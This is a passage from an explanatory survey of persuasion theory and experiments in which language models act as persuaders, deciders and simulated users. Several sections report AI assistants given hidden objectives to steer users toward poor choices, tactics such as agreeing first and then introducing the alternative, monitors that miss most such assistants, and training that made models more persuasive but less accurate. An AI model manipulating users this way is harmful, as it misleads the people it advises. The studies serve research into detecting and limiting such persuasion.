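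Suppose the chatbot can give a chatty or a brief answer. The engineer gets 0.8 from a chatty answer and 1 from a brief one, but stays twice as long with the chatty one. If the engineer always engages, the chatbot has no reason to be brief. Refusing a chatty answer shows the chatbot what kind of user the engineer is, but the engineer loses the 0.8 from that answer.

Let γ be the weight that the user gives to the next interaction relative to the current one. In the hardest case, most other users like the tempting item, so the algorithm shows it by default. Accepting the tempting item every time is worth r(tempting)/(1 − γ). Refusing it once and getting the better item from then on is worth γ × r(better)/(1 − γ). Refusal is therefore worthwhile if γ is greater than r(tempting)/r(better), or equivalently if

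1/(1 − γ) > r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting))

The left side is roughly how many interactions ahead the user looks. For the engineer, the right side is 1/0.2 = 5. If the chatty answer were worth 0.95, the right side would be 20. An engineer who doesn't look that far ahead will keep accepting chatty answers, and the chatbot will keep giving them. If enough users share the engineer's preferences, the algorithm may offer the better item from the start, because it predicts that they will refuse the other one.

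A small button for showing disinterest can make steering easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. With a cost of c per press, the user needs to look ahead more than

(r(better) − k × r(tempting) + c) / (r(better) − r(tempting))

interactions, where k is the time the user spends on the better item divided by the time they spend on the tempting one. The formula applies if c is small enough. For the engineer, k is 1/2, and if c is 0.05, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.25. The button helps because the engineer no longer has to refuse every chatty answer to make the point. They can press it and still read just under half of those answers, which makes chattiness no more profitable to the chatbot than brevity.

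Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm correctly learns how they behave. A user who can't tell whether a long conversation helped would not know which answers to refuse. The button also works only if the company lets the algorithm respond to it, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to offer one that users can press so easily.

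## How people and language models behave in these games

Many of the protections in these models depend on the decider discounting biased advice and updating beliefs correctly. Economists have tested in the laboratory how far people do this. More recently, AI researchers have put language models in these games as persuaders, deciders and stand-ins for human users.

### Discounting biased advice

Under cheap talk, a persuader with a larger bias should reveal less, and the decider should rely less on what it says. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found both tendencies in a laboratory version of Crawford and Sobel's game. But persuaders revealed more than in the most informative equilibrium, and deciders relied on the messages more than the theory predicts. This trust does little harm if persuaders are that honest, but it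 would do more harm with an assistant whose training had removed any reluctance to exaggerate.

People are worse at interpreting silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a game in which the persuader could show or withhold information but could not lie. Grossman's argument implies that nearly every persuader should show it. Instead, persuaders showed good news and hid bad news, and deciders who did not get repeated feedback thought too well of those who stayed silent. Someone who buys insurance once every few years gets very little such feedback.

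The theory did better at predicting the effects of commitment. In the insurance example, commitment makes the assistant's messages more informative if the user can't check them, and less informative if the user can. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Guillaume Frechette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego (2022) found that laboratory subjects responded to commitment as predicted in both cases. But some persuaders paid too little attention to commitment, so they revealed too much when deciders could check their messages and too little when they couldn't. Checkable messages were therefore more useful to deciders than the theory predicts. All three experiments fit the view that persuasion works through selected information, if that view is taken to predict which way behaviour changes but not by how much.

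Language models in the decider's role can be much more gullible than people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated, in every turn, that the claim under discussion was true, or that it was false. On a scale from 0 to 100, an ordinary language model in the decider's role moved on average 7.6 points further in response to the repetition than to GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5 moved the model's support for government censorship of the internet from 2.7 to 3.0, while repetition moved it to 92. Moore and colleagues didn't try repetition alone on people, so the result shows a flaw in the models but doesn't measure how much better people would do.

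### Assistants with a hidden objective

A user can discount an assistant's bias only if they suspect it. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed some assistants to lead users towards poor choices in eight kinds of decision, such as investing money or reporting misconduct at work. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played the assistants, and language models given short personality descriptions played the users.

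When an assistant openly argued against what a user wanted, the user often objected and refused. Assistants that planned ahead typically agreed with the user's goal first, then dwelt on its risks, and only then suggested the alternative. With planning and an extra exchange, users accepted the assistant's recommendation in 36% of cases, compared with 15% in the shortest conversations. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the view of discussion as a series of proposals, because the assistant chose when to introduce its option. But Pi and colleagues did not vary the order by itself, and their study was a small hackathon project with no human users.

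Language models asked to spot the malicious assistants hardly ever accused an honest one, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones when asked a yes-or-no question. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead, and treating anything above a low threshold as manipulation, reduced the share missed to 20%.

*Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) tested advice from a current OpenAI model on 25 invented choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advice leaned slightly against a hidden target when the model received the objective directly (−0.156) and slightly towards it when other AI components first reworded the objective (+0.196). The formal models assume that a persuader pursues its objective. For a deployed assistant, this assumption needs to be tested on the whole system.

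### Announcing the rule

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader describes its rule during the conversation instead of committing to it in advance. A car seller, for example, might admit to an 80% chance of lying if the car is bad.

One of their scenarios concerns a farmer whose neighbour wants him to try vertical farming. It works with probability 0.8, in which case he gains 1, and otherwise he loses 5. Without advice, the expected value of trying it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he refuses. Under the neighbour's rule, she always recommends vertical farming if it will work, and recommends it 30% of the time if it won't. After a recommendation,

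probability that it works = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

expected value of trying it = 0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 5 ≈ 0.58

The farmer should now agree if he believes the neighbour about her rule. But nothing binds her to it. A neighbour who recommended vertical farming regardless of the truth could make the same announcement, so the announcement is itself cheap talk. He et al. recognise this problem and respond that admitting to some dishonesty makes a persuader more credible than claiming perfect honesty.

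Language models in the farmer's position were easily convinced. The table shows how often they accepted in 1,000 scenarios when the persuader was DeepSeek-V3.1 and their instructions explained Bayesian persuasion.

| Persuader's method | Probabilities and payoffs supplied | Probabilities and payoffs left to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Announced rule, with the calculation | 98% | 89% |
| Announced rule, in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
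| Rhetorical tactics, such as emotional appeals | 38% | 74% |
| Simple conversational approach | 21% | 62% |

A further test suggests that this result supports the first view less strongly than it appears to. He et al. replaced the calculation with one that contained errors, or with one that looked similar but had no bearing on the decision. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both persuader and decider, with 100 scenarios for each version. Deciders who knew about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80% of the time after the correct calculation, 56% after the incorrect one and 75% after the irrelevant one. They apparently noticed errors, but the difference between 80% and 75% is small enough to be chance. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how the calculation looks, which fits the view that persuasion works on how people interpret and reason.

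The deciders did respond to the stakes. When He and colleagues tripled the possible loss, acceptance fell from 96% to 31% for the version with calculations, but only from 58% to 50% for the everyday version. If the farmer stood to lose 15 and the neighbour kept to the same rule, trying vertical farming would have an expected value of about −0.12, so he should refuse.

Twenty-five AI researchers also compared the messages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the announced rules in 63% of comparisons, and liked the everyday version best. Language models used as judges tended to prefer the calculations. Some of the researchers said the calculations seemed authoritative even to readers who had not fully checked them. The researchers were rating messages, not making decisions themselves, so their preferences don't show that an announced rule would change what people do.

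### Whether beliefs move as Bayes' rule requires

Because posteriors average to the prior, a decider who updates correctly should not, on average, move towards the persuader's side. This is hard to reconcile with the usual result of persuasion experiments, in which people move, on average across many topics, towards whatever position the persuader has to defend.

Moore and colleagues found that people in the United States moved towards GPT-5's position in conversations with it. They analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued for the other side. In one group, 32 people discussed general claims, such as that social media make people stupid. In another, 106 people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. In a third, 24 people talked with GPT-5 aloud. All three groups moved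 significantly further towards GPT-5's position than a control group that chatted about something unrelated, although the published totals imply that the control group had only nine members.

The participants may have updated incorrectly, or they may have expected a weaker case than GPT-5 made. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how far people discount advice from an AI system, because the participants learned only afterwards that they had been talking to one.

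Moore and colleagues also scored GPT-5's messages for their use of logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Appeals to authority were correlated with smaller changes of belief, both among the 32 people who discussed general claims and in an earlier set of 750 debates. We would expect this if people discount credentials they can't check, but the correlation doesn't show that this is the cause, and it barely reached statistical significance among the 32 people.

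A second prediction is that the order of the evidence should make no difference once all of it has been presented. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They divided each trial's evidence into three rounds and gave it to language models acting as the court. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

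Verdicts can reasonably differ partway through, when the evidence seen so far differs. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases if it had seen the strongest evidence for conviction and in 22% if it had seen the weakest. But Cheng and colleagues report that every model departed from Bayes' rule, even when instructed to follow it. They compare this to a human tendency to discount later evidence that conflicts with an early impression. An assistant that could choose the order of its points would benefit from such a tendency without leaving anything out.

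### The effect of extra rounds

Extra rounds do not help the persuader when the persuader commits to a rule and the decider updates correctly. However, Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that extra rounds produced large gains for the persuader. They had one language model try to persuade another to support each of 475 claims from collections of human arguments. The decider, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

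| Persuader | Average gain, one round | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The experiment met neither of the theorem's conditions, so these figures don't refute it. Nothing bound the persuader to a rule, and a small language model follows Bayes' rule only roughly. Three rounds also contain more argument than one. A closer test of the theorem would put everything the persuader said over three rounds into a single message.

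The gain from extra rounds also depends heavily on the decider. With Mistral-7B in that role, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 in one round and 1.81 in three. The two extra rounds added only 0.33 because Mistral-7B gave way almost immediately. With Llama-3.1-8B as the decider, they added 1.04.

Human beliefs also changed unevenly over a conversation. Moore and colleagues asked participants for a new rating after every message and sorted 84 of the resulting records into two groups. On average, the 44 people in one group ended up about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, and the 40 in the other ended up about 44 points closer. Most of the second group's movement came early, and part of it later reversed. The two groups differ mainly in how far people moved, so the details of the pattern are uncertain, but it suggests that a persuader who wants an immediate decision would sometimes do best to stop after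 the first strong argument.

### Information and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on people, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations were roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than a written message. Interaction therefore seems to help persuade people too, although a conversation also gives the model room to make more claims.

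The number of checkable factual claims each model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across Hackenburg and colleagues' experimental conditions. Further training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to persuade raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less, consistent with the small differences Hadoux and colleagues found in their experiment on tuition fees.

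This is weaker support than it first seems for the view that persuasion works through selected information. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. Grossman's apple buyers could rule out a lie, but these participants mostly had no chance to check the claims during the conversation, even if they could have done so in principle. A user who reasoned as in the cheap-talk models would have given little weight to a long list of such claims. The participants seem instead to have treated the amount of information as a sign of a good case.

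Cheng and You likewise found that the models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the likely impact of a choice. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it when the decider moved towards the model's side. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 on the seven-point scale. Its gain also rose against two deciders it had not trained with, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against one and from 0.80 to 0.87 against the other. The reward does not depend on whether the evidence is true, so a developer would have to check accuracy separately.

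### Sounding persuasive and winning the argument

If persuasion is an exchange of arguments under rules, a persuader succeeds by leaving the other side with no defensible reply. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform on Prakken's system and compared winning under its rules with seeming persuasive to an audience. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI debaters (three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) took part in 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. Some versions divided the work among several components or looked up arguments in a database.

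A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own, and the platform declared a draw if a debate went on too long. The platform used a language model to classify each sentence as a claim, challenge, concession or other move. Separately, 3,234 people in Britain read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

The readers ranked all nine AI debaters above all thirteen students. But under Prakken's rules, a student whom the readers had ranked fifteenth came first, and students took five of the top ten places. The readers' favorite, a version of GPT-4o with several components and a database, came thirteenth under the rules. In total, 38% of all pairs of debaters were ordered differently in the two rankings.

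Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' fluency hides weak reasoning. The evidence is weaker than the rankings suggest, because each AI debater judged for itself whether it had made a concession that should make it lose the debate. A model trained to be agreeable would lose more often than a stubborn one with the same arguments, as it would under Prakken's own definition of winning. The formal ranking therefore measures some mixture of good argument and unwillingness to concede. There were also few debates for 22 debaters, and Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

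The readers' verdict is more robust, because readers on the left, in the centre and on the right produced nearly the same ranking, even though individuals often disagreed. If users choose advice as these readers did, winning under the rules has limited influence on what persuades them, much as in Hadoux and colleagues' experiment.

### Simulated deciders

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model to simulate the user. Cheng and You checked their simulated decider by asking 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found its changes of mind reasonable in direction and size. This shows that the simulation is plausible to an onlooker, but not that the reviewers would have changed their own minds by the same amount. The contrast between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also shows how much can depend on the choice of model.

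Moore and colleagues tried to build a better simulated decider. It has a small network of linked beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention spans and that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate points, a fixed rule adjusts the beliefs, and the language model then writes a reply that fits them. Repetition alone moved this decider less than GPT-5's arguments did.

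The ranking of persuaders depended on the decider. Moore and colleagues ranked bare repetition against five recent language models. Repetition came second of six when an ordinary language model played the decider, first when that model also received a description of the belief network, and last when the network itself was the decider. A company that used an ordinary language model to compare persuaders could therefore conclude that repetition works better than argument.

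Whether the network resembles people is less certain. GPT-5.4 rated the human likeness of the network's conversations at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the two ordinary simulations. But when Moore and colleagues used the simulations to predict how particular people's beliefs would change, the average errors were nearly identical, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both ordinary simulations on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this result, which covered a single claim and 76 people, a pilot.

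Researchers can also give the simulated decider an explicit formula for its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues described several updating rules to language models, including Grether's and a cautious rule under which the decider moves only part of the way to the correct posterior. The cautious rule shifted GPT-5's decisions in the expected direction. After a first round of strong evidence for conviction, GPT-5 convicted in 26% of cases instead of 87%. GPT-OSS-120B's conviction rate instead rose from 94% to 98%.

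Cheng and colleagues trained three smaller models by rewarding them for stating the belief that the formula implied. This reduced their average error by 26.5% when the formula's parameters were outside the range used in training, but the remaining error was between 0.17 and 0.23. An error of that size is enough to make a user who should believe there is a 40% chance that policy A is better believe the chance is above 50%.

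They also estimated Grether's two parameters, α and β, for 446 Old Bailey sessions covering 56,623 cases. For the stronger models, instructions based on these estimates matched the real verdicts 4.7% to 9.1% better than a description of a judge's character did. Each session's estimates come from its own verdicts, so part of the advantage may reflect how readily that court convicted. Juries, not judges, reached those verdicts, so the parameters describe a group's decisions rather than one person's reasoning.

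Simulating the decider is safest when nobody has to persuade it. In Collina and colleagues' test of market alignment, for instance, the simulated user only judged moral scenarios. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a persuader on the simulation, because the persuader learns whatever works on that particular decider. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader against a language model with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. Under one of their rules, the decider becomes permanently immune to a tactic that the persuader has used more than twice without progress.

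After each turn, Liu and colleagues put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the decider, including whether it had become more open to the proposal. Let B be the decider's average probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no". The reward for turn t was proportional to

(B after turn t − B after turn t − 1) / 2

Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the total change in B, so the persuader can't increase its total reward by prolonging the conversation. Another reward depended on the decider's final decision. In 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for the best model without this training. Outright refusals were about equally common for all of them, and the trained model did better mainly because fewer of its conversations ended without a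 decision.

A company could not read a customer's probabilities in this way, but it wouldn't need to after training. The persuader's success with customers would then depend on whether the designers' rules for resistance were right. Real customers may tire of a tactic sooner than simulated ones do, or may never become immune to it.
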